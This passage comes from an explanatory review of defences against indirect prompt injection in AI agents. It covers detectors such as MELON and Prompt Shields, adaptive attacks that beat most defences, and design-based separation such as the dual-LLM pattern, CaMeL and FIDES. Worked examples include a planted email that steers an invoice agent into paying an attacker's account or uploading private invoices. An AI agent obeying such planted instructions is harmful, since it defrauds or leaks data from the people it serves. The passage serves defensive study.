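| MELON | 68.0 | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| MELON, with the user's request repeated | 76.3 | 68.7 | 0.3 |

MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real risks rather than errors, which is debatable because the user did want the work done. An ordinary invoice could cause the same problem, because it contains payment instructions that the employee has asked the agent to follow.

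The masked run roughly doubles the cost of calling the model. MELON also misses attacks that work through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, because it compares only tool calls. Such attacks made up 73% of the 66 successful attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined.

The paper's title calls the defence provable, but the proof covers a version with many masked runs, each using a different neutral request. If *n* runs make independent errors, the chance of a false alarm is at most

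exp(−2*n*(*θ* − *μ*)²)

where *θ* is the alarm threshold and *μ* is the average similarity between the runs when nothing is wrong. With *n* at 100, *θ* at 0.5 and *μ* at 0.3, this is about 0.03%. A similar formula bounds the missed attacks. The main experiments used one masked run, however, and a hundred would be very expensive. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a wording that escapes notice under one neutral request may escape under most of them.

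### What a false alarm rate of 1% costs

Suppose a firm's agents read 100,000 documents, of which 100 are malicious. A detector flags 95% of the malicious documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 95 attacks and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless documents, which is 999. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

The detector is good, but harmless documents are so much more common than harmful ones that it raises more than ten false alarms for every correct one. For half its alarms to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

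Zhong and colleagues tested several detectors on 5,000 injected texts and 5,000 harmless ones. Applying their rates to the same 100,000 documents gives the last two columns here:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless documents flagged out of 99,900 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennervate, on Llama 3 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 839 | 10.6% |
| TaskTracker, on Llama 3 | 6.1% | 3.7% | 3,736 | 2.5% |
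| ProtectAI-v2, a classifier | 46.5% | 2.5% | 2,517 | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked to judge the text | 24.1% | 7.1% | 7,093 | 1.1% |
| Prompt-Guard, a classifier | 1.2% | 69.9% | 69,870 | 0.1% |

A firm shouldn't expect these exact rates on its own documents. Zhu and colleagues tested a classifier built on DeBERTa, the language model ProtectAI-v2 also uses, and it raised false alarms on 61.9% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. The rate may be this high partly because an agent reads several texts per task, and the classifier can misjudge any of them. If the false alarm rate is 1% per document and the mistakes are independent, an agent that reads ten documents per task will encounter at least one false alarm in 9.6% of its tasks.

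One malicious document in 1,000 is also a high rate for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 8 pages per million, and at that rate about one in 1,300 of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An inbox targeted by a criminal could have a much higher rate than one in 1,000, and more of the alarms would then be correct.

If the firm blocks everything the detector flags, its agents lose 999 harmless documents. These probably include many that the agents need, since invoices and setup guides are full of instructions to the reader. Blocking also gives an attacker a way to disrupt the firm, because one planted sentence can keep the assistant from using a genuine document. Partly for this reason, Zhong and colleagues designed Rennervate to delete suspicious words.

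Human review avoids most of these losses but takes time. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing 1,094 alarms takes 91 hours, or nearly an hour for each attack found. Staff who see ten false alarms for every real one may start to approve flagged items without checking them.

A second check can help if it uses different evidence, such as whether the sender is new. Suppose it recognises 90% of the attacks among the flagged documents and wrongly keeps 5% of the harmless ones. About 86 attacks and 50 harmless documents would remain flagged, so 63% of the alarms would be right, but another nine or ten attacks would be missed. Microsoft does something similar by sending its classifier's alerts to the portal where security staff see a firm's other alerts, so that staff can connect the two. If both checks look for the same suspicious phrases, however, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the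 gain will be smaller.

### When an attack reads like ordinary business

The main objection to screening is that a well-written attack may contain nothing suspicious. OpenAI reports that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks. It argues that recognising these attacks is as hard as recognising a lie, and that the filter often lacks the necessary context.

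OpenAI cites an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email read like a friendly follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring and listed tasks for the week, one of which led to an employee's personal details leaving the firm. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one particular user request.

A filter would need information on whether the meeting had taken place and whether the firm used the service named in the email. The same problem arises if the cleaning company's email asks the assistant to upload unpaid invoices for "annual reconciliation", since a genuine supplier might write that too. Hines and colleagues make the related point that a request to transfer money can be harmless when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a document.

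The objection applies most strongly to classifiers that process only the incoming text. MELON takes the user's request into account, and an output check can detect that a file is about to go to an unknown address. Neither method depends on determining whether the email is honest, though both can fail in other ways.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their attacks in response to it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against the adaptive attackers, the rate was above 90% for most of the 12. The screening methods included these:

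| Defence | Attack success rate with adaptive attackers |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Three classifiers: Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Above 90% |
| PIGuard, another classifier | 71% |
| MELON, attacker without explicit knowledge of it | 76% |
| MELON, attacker with full knowledge of it | 95% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting. But when more than 500 people competed to break some of the defences, they beat spotlighting 265 times and MELON 69 times. Training was no more reliable as a defence. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

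Nasr and colleagues found that many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful. The classifiers could have flagged them only by also flagging many more harmless texts. Lowering the threshold would therefore worsen the base-rate problem by adding to the 999 false alarms in the example. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

These results show that a determined attacker can get through, but not how often criminals will. The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power, and against the classifiers they could see the detector's score for each attempt. A criminal who emails the invoice assistant gets no score from the firm, but he may be able to get one elsewhere, because some of these classifiers are openly available and Microsoft sells access to its own.

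### What an imperfect filter is worth

Defenders of screening reply that a filter can be useful without stopping every attacker. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, and call detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence.

Microsoft uses them in this way. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft describes three layers:

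| Layer | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Preventing the injection | Careful system prompts, spotlighting |
| Detecting the injection | Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft keeps updating, with alerts to security staff |
| Preventing the harm | Access controls, blocked routes for data, the user's consent to certain actions |

Microsoft calls the measures in the first two layers probabilistic, meaning they make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. Some measures in the third are deterministic and can guarantee that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers such guarantees but says that detecting injections with certainty is still an unsolved research problem. It therefore designs its products on the assumption that some injections will get through, as EchoLeak and ReLeak both did. It has also extended its screening to programmers' computers,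 where it says Defender blocks injections aimed at coding agents before the harmful action runs.

There is good evidence that filters stop low-effort attacks. MELON cut the success rate of the strongest fixed attack on GPT-4o from 51.0% to 1.0%. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few templates, which a classifier can learn quickly. However, the models in that study mostly did not follow them even without a filter, so a filter may add little there.

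A filter can also expose an attacker who needs several tries, as long as someone notices the real alarm among the false ones. If the filter has only a 30% chance of flagging each of the attacker's emails, and the results are independent, five different emails will set off at least one alarm 83% of the time.

There is less evidence that filters make attackers work harder. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. One of the few relevant results comes from *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026). Its filter splits retrieved text into short passages and keeps the ones that best match the user's question and each other, rather than looking for attacks, on the theory that an injected instruction is usually about something else. On long documents, fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.31% of the time. An attacker who knew the method and all its settings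 raised the rate to 23.20%, but most attempts still failed.

Phan and colleagues designed that attacker themselves, and outsiders may build a stronger one, as they did against MELON. The theory behind the filter also fits the invoice assistant poorly, because a criminal's email about paying the cleaning company is highly relevant to a request to pay that company. The filter would probably keep the email.

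## The case for separating untrusted data by design

Training and screening both try to keep an attacker's text from fooling the model, and both sometimes fail. Supporters of separation by design assume the model will be fooled at some point, so they design the software around it to keep a fooled model from doing much harm.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Microsoft gives developers a similar rule of thumb, that anything an agent can do at its user's request it can also do because of a model's mistake or a prompt injection.

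In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is useless, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. This is too harsh, since filters do stop careless attackers. But nobody would accept a 1% failure rate from a defence against SQL injection, and Willison wants agents held to the same standard.

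Meeting that standard means giving up some of an agent's abilities. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they propose building agents that are deliberately unable to do some tasks.

### One model to act and another to read

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them and refers to each piece by a variable name.

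The invoice assistant would then pay the cleaning company's bill like this:

1. The controller gives the employee's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest invoice. The controller fetches the email, stores it as EMAIL1 and tells the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for the amount and account number in EMAIL1. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the answers as AMOUNT1 and ACCOUNT1.
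4. The privileged model asks to pay AMOUNT1 to ACCOUNT1. The controller fills in the real values and calls the payment tool.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to upload the firm's other invoices, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't upload anything. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer directly only if the controller can verify that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice".

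Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one careless new feature that shows raw text to the privileged model would undo the protection. It also relies on the user, because an attacker's text can still appear in a summary on the employee's screen and persuade her to paste private data into a website.

The dual-model pattern has another flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind described two years later. It protects the sequence of steps (the control flow) but not the values that pass between them (the data flow). If the criminal's email gives the account number as 4471, the quarantined model returns 4471, and the controller follows the same steps and pays that account.

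### CaMeL, a program written before anything is read

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is the DeepMind researchers' answer to this flaw. They introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), whose first author, Debenedetti, was also the first author of the AgentDojo paper. As Willison explains, CaMeL keeps the two models but makes the privileged one write its whole plan as a short program, in a restricted version of the Python language. For the cleaning bill, the program might be:

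```
email   = find_latest_invoice("cleaning company")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the employee's request alone. No email can add a line to it, because the model hasn't read any email yet.
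2. The program passes untrusted text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as a number.
3. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which earlier values each new value came from. It attaches this provenance to the value in tags called capabilities, which also list who may read the value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the firm's policies. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

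In the program above, the interpreter records that the account number came from an email. If the firm's policy is to pay only accounts from a trusted source, the interpreter stops the payment. A better program would take the account number from the supplier records, and the payment would go to 4417.

The design can keep the emails private from the company that supplies the planning model. Extracting an account number is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the firm's own computers.

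This design also requires developers to document the format of each tool's output in advance, because the privileged model has to write code that handles the output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out this information. An ordinary agent doesn't need it because it can work out the format by looking at the output. A fixed plan also works badly when something unexpected happens, and Xiang and colleagues point out that even a harmless error, such as a missing software component, can break it.

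### How labels combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a method decades older than language models. The method labels each piece of data by trust and secrecy, carries the labels through every computation and blocks forbidden uses. *SPA* (2026) applies it to agents that keep data between requests. The paper traces the secrecy rules to the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps secrets from unauthorised readers, and the trust rules to the Biba model, which keeps unreliable data from influencing important actions. Both are classic models in computer security.

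Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the mathematics for agents. In the simplest version, the label of a value *x*, written *L*(*x*), has two parts:

- integrity, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U);
- secrecy, which is public (P) or secret (S).

The symbol ⊑ means "is no more restricted than", so T ⊑ U and P ⊑ S. The symbol ⊔, called a join, combines two labels by taking the more restricted option in each part. If an agent computes a value from *x* and *y*, the label of the result is

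*L*(*x*) ⊔ *L*(*y*)

For example, an agent might combine a trusted, secret contract with an untrusted, public web page. The result is labeled (T, S) ⊔ (U, P) = (U, S), or untrusted and secret, because any untrusted input makes the result untrusted and any secret input makes it secret.

Each action has a requirement *R* for each value it uses. The action runs only if *L*(*v*) ⊑ *R* for every such value *v*. These are the labels in the invoice assistant:

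| Value | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and request | The developer and the employee | (T, P) |
| Decision to make a payment | The planning model, from the request alone | (T, P) |
| Account 4417 and the monthly maximum | Supplier records and contract | (T, S) |
| The email | Inbox search | (U, S) |
| Account 4471 | Quarantined model, from the email | (U, S) |
| Amount due | Quarantined model, from the email | (U, S) |
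| Note that links the supplier to 4471 | Supplier records and the email | (T, S) ⊔ (U, S) = (U, S) |

Suppose the firm requires a trusted decision and a trusted account number for every payment. Both may be secret, because the bank has to receive them, so the requirement for each is (T, S). The amount may be untrusted, since it can only come from the invoice, but it must not exceed the monthly maximum in the contract. The checks then give these results:

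| Proposed action | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the amount due to 4417 | The account is (T, S), which meets (T, S) | The payment goes through |
| Pay the amount due to 4471 | The account is (U, S), and U is more restricted than T | The software blocks it or asks the employee |
| Upload other invoices to an address in the email | The invoices are secret and the address is untrusted | The software blocks it |
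| Save the note that gives 4471 | Memory accepts untrusted, secret data | The software saves the note with its label |

The dual-model pattern would have let the payment to 4471 through. The label also helps next month, because the note is still labeled untrusted when the assistant retrieves it, so the assistant can't use its account number for another payment.

The check depends only on where a value came from. If the cleaning company really changes its bank account and announces this by email, the software blocks the correct payment too. A false amount still goes through if it is below the monthly maximum.

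Labels can also name people. If the finance and legal teams may read a contract, and the finance team and one manager may read an invoice, only the finance team may read a summary of both. The summary's integrity label instead lists everyone who could have written to either document, because any of them could have influenced the summary.

### FIDES, a planner that sees what it safely can

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these rules into a system called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). Its planning model works in the usual agent loop, choosing each step after the last one has finished, whereas CaMeL's writes a whole program in advance.

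In an ordinary loop, the model's whole context is labeled untrusted as soon as it reads its first email, and from then on it can't make a payment. FIDES avoids this by checking each part of a tool result before the model sees it. If a part would make the context's label more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, leaving the other parts visible. In an email, the model might see a trusted date next to a variable that hides the message.

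The planning model can use a hidden variable in three ways. It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, ask a quarantined model a question about it, or open it and accept the more restricted label. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable with its own label.

Some tasks require the planner to use information from the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner's next step depends on whether the emails contain a request, so it sends the quarantined model a question that allows only yes or no, and reads only that answer.

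FIDES records this limit in the label, along with integrity and secrecy. It ranks a yes-or-no answer lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text, which can carry far more of an attacker's influence. A firm can then let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no but not on an untrusted paragraph. This is reasonable for a calendar event, but it would be a mistake if the question were whether the manager had approved an invoice, because the attacker would only need to control that one answer.

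Microsoft included an experimental version of this design in its toolkit for building agents in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. One report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The agent may be fooled into reading the file, but the file's contents are private and the tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

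The developers acknowledge several limits. If a programmer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its output as trusted and public. This is the most dangerous default, and the developers have asked users whether to reverse it. When the main model reads an untrusted report directly, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless a developer explicitly removes the report.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme form of this "label explosion", in which labels accumulate until every value carries all of them and the software can no longer use them to tell values apart. It proposes authenticated provenance as one remedy. If a supplier digitally signed its invoices, for instance, a firm could give them a less restrictive label than it gives ordinary emails.

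### Patterns for narrower agents

A firm that doesn't want to build an interpreter or label all its data can still separate part of the work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little for outside text, but the agent can't use what it finds |
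| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading anything | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the software combines the answers | Each document can still misreport itself |
| Dual model | A privileged model acts and a quarantined one reads | The values that the quarantined model returns |
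| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The same values, unless policies check where they came from |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's text once it has turned it into a query | The query itself |

Unlike the others, context minimisation guards against hostile text in the user's own message. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to trick it into giving a large discount. The software turns the message into a search of current offers, then deletes the message before the model writes the reply.

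Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices among a firm's files and emails them to the accounts department. A simple agent reads all the files together, so one malicious file could make the agent send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At most, a malicious file is then wrongly counted as an invoice, a result the attacker could also get by writing a fake invoice.

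"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" also applies its patterns to ten kinds of agent. An email and calendar assistant can use three of them. It can fix its plan before reading untrusted data, split the work between two models so that the one reading untrusted data can't use tools, or write a program that carries out the task. For a coding agent, the paper lists only the two-model pattern. This fits its argument that security is harder to guarantee as an agent's job gets broader.

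### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports these results from CaMeL's developers. A guarantee would be well worth the loss of seven percentage points.

CaMeL completed far fewer tasks in another group's test. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter on the benchmark's original 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%) without an attack and 195 of the 629 (31.0%) under attack. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 in the same test. Developers of a rival defence have less reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and missing descriptions of the tools' output could explain part of the gap. A firm that installs CaMeL without similar preparation can't count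 on completing 77% of tasks.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. These are the shares of tasks completed with no attack, in percent:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with labels and policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

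Hiding data in variables recovers about eight percentage points of task completion on average compared with adding labels to an ordinary agent. But FIDES still completed only 50.0% of tasks, compared with 84.3% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest in their conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Some of the tasks FIDES fails to complete are ones it is supposed to refuse. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file makes the context untrusted. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes, but FIDES would still refuse tasks like the banking ones.

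Costa and colleagues' classification of the 97 tasks shows how much separating untrusted data could help. By their percentages, an agent can complete 26 of the tasks by passing data along unread. Another 51 need a quarantined model to process text, but the sequence of steps doesn't depend on the result. In the remaining 20, the agent has to learn something from the data before it can choose its next step. These make up over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks but at most 10% in the other two workplaces.

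After manual review, 152 attacks had succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's own scoring had counted three successes with the checks on. In their review, Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, cases that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed only some text. This amounts to defining success as breaking the policy, so the result wouldn't show whether a policy was too lax.

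The labels were also better than a firm could expect in practice. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm has to guess which fields an attacker will use. The zero result is therefore good evidence that FIDES enforces its rules, but not that a firm will choose the right rules.

AgentDojo may not test the policies much. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), whose system lets a reading model use tools under label-based restrictions, reports that both this system and CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in its test even with policy enforcement off. The simplest version of Costa and colleagues' planner, which never opens a variable, also withstood every attack without policies. This is probably because most of the benchmark's attacks try to add a tool call, which separating the models already prevents. The policies are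 meant to stop a different kind of attack, such as changing 4417 to 4471 inside a call the user wanted.

### What it costs to run

Separation uses more computing because it adds calls to a model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), defences that control an agent's execution used up to three times as much computing.

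Other defences of this general kind use fewer tokens. *AgentSys* (2026), from the developers of another competitor, reports that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-4o-mini, while Progent used 2.60 million and DRIFT used 2.37 million.

Costa and colleagues say only that they didn't optimise FIDES and that each question to the quarantined model adds a turn. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports measured token overheads for agents that operate a computer's screen: 1.88 times for one built on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one built on FIDES. The FIDES agent calls its planner again at every step with the full history, while the CaMeL agent plans once. The gap might be smaller on AgentDojo, where tasks don't involve long series of clicks.

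None of these figures includes employees' time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that research on such defences has measured their drawbacks mainly by the share of tasks completed. A firm also has to write the policies, keep them up to date and respond to the software's requests for approval. CaMeL's developers list this burden among its limits, and Willison worries that people who see too many requests will approve all of them.

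### What the guarantee covers

If the policies, labels and interpreter are correct and the user's input is trustworthy, no tool call runs with data whose label breaks the policy, whatever either model writes. In CaMeL, untrusted text also can't add a tool call to the plan. More persuasive wording therefore doesn't help an attacker trigger an action that the rules forbid, even over 1,000 attempts.

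Each condition can fail in the invoice assistant:

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Correct policies | To save time, the firm allows payments to any account number in an email |
| Correct labels | An employee copies 4471 from an email into the supplier records, which the software labels as trusted |
| Trustworthy user input | The employee pastes an attacker's text into her request, and the planner follows it |
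| Sound interpreter | A programming error drops a label, or a tool call reaches the bank without a check |

Even when all four hold, the guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the agent's work. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent would then send the right person an empty message without breaking any rule.

Security also depends on which outputs the software checks. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless, so FIDES checks policies only before tool calls, though they say a developer can add checks on replies. EchoLeak took data out of Copilot through an image in a reply. Even with perfect labels, a system that doesn't check replies could leak data the same way.

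Data can also leak through the agent's choices. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data never flows directly into a public place, but an outsider may still be able to infer secrets from which tools the agent calls. Preventing this would require forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses computer-checked proofs to study such leaks. He compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any secrets that they couldn't tell apart using the twin. This definition allows disclosures that the user intended, such as having an assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks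 for a meeting.

For simplified versions of the dual-model design, Dongol proves the following:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Two models without tags | It leaks, because the quarantined model can copy private notes into an answer that the plan sends |
| Two models with CaMeL-style tags | It is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but it also refuses the honest reply |
| The same, if the attacker can see refused requests | It leaks when a refusal shows the request and the answer depends on the notes |
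| Tags, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | It leaks |

In the last design, the plan sends either a 1 or a 0 to an outsider. Both values are public, so every check passes. But if an injection fools the quarantined model, its answer can depend on the private notes, and the outsider learns something about them from which number arrives. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions that determined them, but Dongol leaves the proof for later work.

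This kind of leak is slow, because each choice between two messages reveals at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, or about 26.6 bits (log₂ 100,000,000), so an attacker needs 27 such choices to learn it. The attacker can't add branches to a fixed plan, but if the plan repeats a branch for every incoming email and gives the quarantined model the account number each time, 27 emails are enough.

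Dongol also proves a result for a simpler defence, in which the software withdraws every tool that an injection could misuse. If the software does this by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores the tools, any plan is secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call. If the software withdraws the tools only after the agent has read an email, the model can obey the email before the tools are gone. But an agent without its email tool can't answer the message it has just read. Dongol adds that software that denies every call is trivially secure by his definition, so a firm has to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

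Dongol's proofs concern leaks, and he sets aside attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything. The payment to 4471 can be such an attack, so the integrity check on the account number, rather than the proofs, stops it.

The theorems also rest on seven assumptions about the software. For example, every tool call must pass through the checks, and showing the user a reply must not load an image from an attacker's server. A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations doesn't count as a trusted source. The assumptions fail if an agent retrieves memories from earlier sessions, as the invoice assistant does.

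## The case for letting plans change under restricted review

CaMeL gets its guarantee by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads anything. Xiang and colleagues at Nvidia think a general-purpose agent can't work that way because it has to change both its plan and its permissions as it learns more. They argue that the software around the agent should restrict how outside text can influence those changes. Their March 2026 position paper proposes this design without building or testing it.

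### Plans that fail without an attacker

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The agent plans to call a web address that the service has replaced, so the call returns an error. A useful agent would look up the current documentation, switch to the new address and adjust the code that reads the reply. An agent that can't revise its plan can only repeat the failing call.

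The second example is a coding agent that has to run a program's tests and fix whatever fails. It is easy to plan in advance to run the tests, read the failure log, and repair the code, but the repair depends on what the log contains. One failure might come from an off-by-one error in a boundary check, and another from two processes interfering with each other. Each repair can also change what fails next.

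A developer could add branches to the plan for the errors she expects. Xiang and colleagues reply that nobody can list every error in advance, and that an attacker who controls the outside data may be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

Permissions have the same problem. An agent investigating a crash may need a log file it has no permission to read, and that log may point to further files. If the firm fixes permissions at the start, it must either leave the agent stuck or grant it far more access than most tasks need.

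The paper also criticises one of CaMeL's rules for payments, which allows a transfer only if the user named the recipient. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill sent from a certain email address, the recipient's details may be in the bill, and the rule blocks a legitimate payment. The rule can also be too loose, because it doesn't check the amount. The criticism is fair, but in the invoice assistant the rule's strictness stops the payment to 4471. A firm that relaxes the rule needs another way to tell the two account numbers apart.

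### How the proposed system works

The design separates the plan, which describes how the agent might do the task, from the policy, which states what it is allowed to do. The parts work in a loop:

1. The orchestrator, usually a language model, turns the user's request into a plan and a policy.
2. The approver, usually another model, checks both. It can send them back or ask the user.
3. The executor, also a model, turns the next step of the plan into a specific tool call.
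4. The policy enforcer allows or blocks the call. It may use fixed rules, a model or a person's decision.
5. If the enforcer allows the call, the environment (the web, files and outside services) returns a result. If not, the enforcer tells the executor that it has refused.
6. The executor reports to the orchestrator, which may revise the plan, the policy or both.

In the billing example, the error arrives at step 5, and at step 6 the orchestrator proposes the new address, taken from a documentation page that an attacker may have written. The dual-model design avoids this danger by withholding the reading model's findings from the planning model. Xiang and colleagues deliberately let such information reach the planning model, and they identify the central research problem as distinguishing harmless changes from malicious ones.

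Fixed rules can prevent some of the harm, for instance by forbidding the agent to write outside its project folder. But it's hard to write a rule that determines whether the new address belongs to the same billing service or to a data source that an attacker has added. That takes some understanding of the task, which a language model has, but the attacker's page can fool a model that reads it.

Their answer is to use a model as the judge while restricting both what it reads and what it decides. The software turns the feedback into a short record with fixed fields, and the judge never reads the page itself. For the billing agent, the record might contain:

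| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User's task | Fetch last week's sales and plot the trend |
| Failed call | Old invoice address, retired |
| Proposed change | Call a new address on the same server |
| Origin of the new address | Documentation page |

The judge then decides only whether this change fits the user's task. Training a model to resist attacks in this narrow job should also be easier than training it to resist them in every text and task.

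### Two proposals for restricting the model

The first proposal separates recognising an instruction from deciding to follow it. An injection works only if the model treats the planted text as something to obey. The model would therefore write out every instruction it intends to follow, and the software would search for the same wording in the user's request and in the outside text to find where each one came from. The firm could then choose between three settings:

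- The software blocks every instruction that came from outside.
- The user approves each outside instruction, or each sensitive kind.
- The agent predicts, before opening a source, whether it should contain instructions at all. An installation guide should, but most news articles shouldn't. The software rejects instructions from sources where the agent expected none. A model judges the others from a record of the task so far, without reading the source.

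An attacker could tell the model not to reveal its instructions. Xiang and colleagues reply that this is itself an instruction, which the software can trace if the model writes it out. But if the model silently obeys, the software has nothing to trace. Xiang and colleagues hypothesize that training a model to list its instructions faithfully is easier than training it to ignore malicious ones. The software's search for matching words could also fail when the model rephrases what it read.

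This proposal has an advantage over training alone. A model trained to ignore injections may skip the planted command and still use the rest of the document. If the software detects that the cleaning company's email contains a command to update the assistant's notes, that is a reason to distrust the account number in the same email.

In the second proposal, a model writes a small program for each step to check what that step returns. Suppose a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its investor page. The program accepts a number only from the revenue cell of the right table and records where on the page it found the figure. It ignores all paragraphs, so an instruction in one never reaches the agent. An attacker who can edit the table can still change the number, and the program may fail if the model guesses the page's layout wrong.

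### When only the user knows

Even a perfect model couldn't carry out some requests without clarification. If a user asks for a summary of all urgent emails, she might mean emails that mention a deadline within 24 hours or emails she has given a certain label. The agent can't tell which from the emails, so it has to ask her.

In a harder case, a developer asks a coding agent to look into a bug report and propose a fix. The report lists commands for reproducing the bug, one of which downloads a program from the internet and runs it. Running that command fits the request, but it is also what an attacker would want the agent to do. Human developers also make the mistake of running such commands. Whether the agent should take the risk depends on the firm's rules and the developer's wishes, which a better model can't supply.

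Asking the user too many questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the agent ask most of its questions at the start and learn the user's preferences over time, as a new human assistant would. But an attacker could poison those stored preferences, as they could the agent's other memories.

### What outside text can still influence in four systems

Several existing defences already contain parts of this design. They differ in how far an attacker's text can reach.

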